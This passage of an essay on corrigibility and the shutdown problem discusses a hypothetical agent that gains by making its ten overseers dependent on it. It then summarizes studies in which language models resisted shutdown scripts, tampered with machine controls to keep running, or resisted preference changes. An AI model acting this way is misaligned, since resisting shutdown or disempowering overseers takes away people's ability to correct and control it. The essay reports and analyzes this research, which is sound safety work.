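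Soares and colleagues similarly wrote that a system would ideally somehow understand that it may be flawed, but they were not close to formalizing this. The comment therefore fairly describes what indifference leaves out. The approaches it suggests have their own difficulties, since an agent that is uncertain about its goal defers only if its prior is good enough and it expects people's answers to be reliable.

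In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a lack of humility can cause trouble even when the goal contains no mistake. He considers an agent that aims at human welfare, is certain of its goal and doesn't expect people to correct any errors it makes. Killing everyone would defeat this goal, but managing the few people who can overrule the agent might not.

Suppose a million people each have 1 point of welfare, and ten of them can overrule the agent. The agent expects a 1 per cent chance that they will overrule it in a way that loses 10,000 points, an expected loss of 100. It could prevent this by making the ten completely dependent on it. Even if this destroyed all their welfare, it would lose only 10 points, so expected total welfare would still be 90 points higher. Designers who read the utility function would find that it counts everyone's welfare correctly, but the agent would still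 have a motive to take away the ten people's control.

The result depends on the harm being limited to the ten overseers. If losing real control lowered everybody's welfare by a thousandth of a point, the total loss would be 1,000 points, and the agent would leave the overseers alone. It would also have a reason to do so if it thought their corrections were often right. Clark considers this the most important exception, because it doesn't weaken as the population grows. He also notes that his argument doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences.

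### What reading the function made possible

The studies are also a strong argument for transparency. The researchers were able to find the flaws on paper, before anyone built an agent, only because they could read the utility functions.

The flaw in the correction term f is visible in its formula, which has a minus sign in front of the expected value of U_S. If someone had instead tested an agent with this term by pressing its button a thousand times, the agent would have shut down every time, because after a press it follows U_S. The test would not have revealed that the agent omits the stop function from heavy machinery unless the tester happened to include a construction project.

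Reading the goal would also help with a disagreement about training. In the discussion of MIRI's account, the researcher Max Harms wrote that it may be possible, without a major theoretical breakthrough, to build an agent whose only top-level goal is to be corrigible, though he attached so many conditions that he wouldn't bet his career on it. Another commenter objected that an agent with a different goal might strategically behave the same way during testing, and that developers couldn't distinguish the two with current training methods. If developers could read the goal, they could check which kind of agent they had.

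Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason to work with explicit functions even if future systems learn their goals in training. They compare training an AI without a clear idea of the intended result to teaching addition when you know only a few sums, such as 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16. A teacher who doesn't know the general rule will find it hard to choose good examples or to test whether the learner has understood. A correct formula for corrigibility wouldn't guarantee that training produced it, but developers would at least know what to aim for.

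Transparency therefore helps the designers, who can reject a bad function and look for a better one. It doesn't supply the better function.

### Evidence from trained language models

Developers can't check a large language model this way. They train it on text and tasks, and its code contains no utility function. Researchers therefore have to study how it behaves.

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in an experiment that Thorstad summarizes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

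When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown should take priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda had studied an earlier version of this experiment in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025). They used a stricter measure, counting Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if its next action was to request the task that would shut it down. They ran 1,000 trials per condition.

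| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Complete the tasks, with no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and the way to comply is to request the next task | 100% |
| As above, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after the tasks are finished | 100% |

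The third and fourth sets of instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 trials. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had received conflicting instructions and were trying to complete what they took to be the main task. Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that getting around the shutdown might be the real puzzle. The researchers didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation and warned that resistance might return in a modified setting. Even with no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

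An employee of Palisade Research, the group behind the original experiment, thought this explanation was incomplete. Some models still resisted after explicit instructions about priority, and they resisted more when the instructions came from the developer instead of the user. Making the maths problems harder had almost no effect, although Gemini's reasoning had included a reference to how simple they were.

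The theory doesn't require a desire to survive, so the absence of one isn't evidence against the theory. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems may be following the same logic as the broom that jams its switch. One commenter on the reanalysis made this argument. Someone replied that a model protecting a task it has just been given is different from one that tries to preserve itself in every setting. The difference matters in practice because a clear instruction can remove the first kind of resistance. A broom with a fixed utility function would ignore such an instruction unless the function already gave it weight.

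More recent studies have used more realistic tasks. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office and computing jobs that they could do properly or by a shortcut. In one job, a model could finish its analyses before the scheduled removal of its virtual machine, or tamper with the controls to keep the machine running. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Blocking the proper route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classified the models' behaviour and did not infer their motives.

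In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, published a still larger test, *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Over 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. In those sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had verified the request. Some models said they wanted to finish their work first, but Biyani and colleagues caution that these explanations don't establish the models' motive.

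Removing the signature check made most models less compliant. On the second set of tasks, the failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Failing to comply isn't always a fault, because a shutdown request may come from someone with no authority to make it. When the researchers hid 32 such requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them and Fable 5 for one. The 2015 model leaves out this problem because, in it, anyone who presses the button is entitled to do so.

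None of these results confirms or refutes the theorems, which describe only how an agent will behave if it maximizes the expected value of a particular function. A model may resist because it misunderstood its instructions or doubted that the request was genuine, and it may comply because it isn't a maximizer, values obedience, or recognized the test. Clark leaves open whether trained models internally represent shutdown as a loss.

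This uncertainty should limit what either side concludes. Yudkowsky and Soares say informed people had long predicted the result of a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences. A commenter complained that pessimists treat such findings as support for their theory, but reply that it is only about superintelligence when someone finds a simpler explanation. The complaint is fair, because anyone who counts resistance in today's models as evidence for the theory must also count compliance as evidence against it.

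To test the theorems directly, researchers would need an agent whose utility function and decision rule they knew, like the one in Holtman's simulated car factory.
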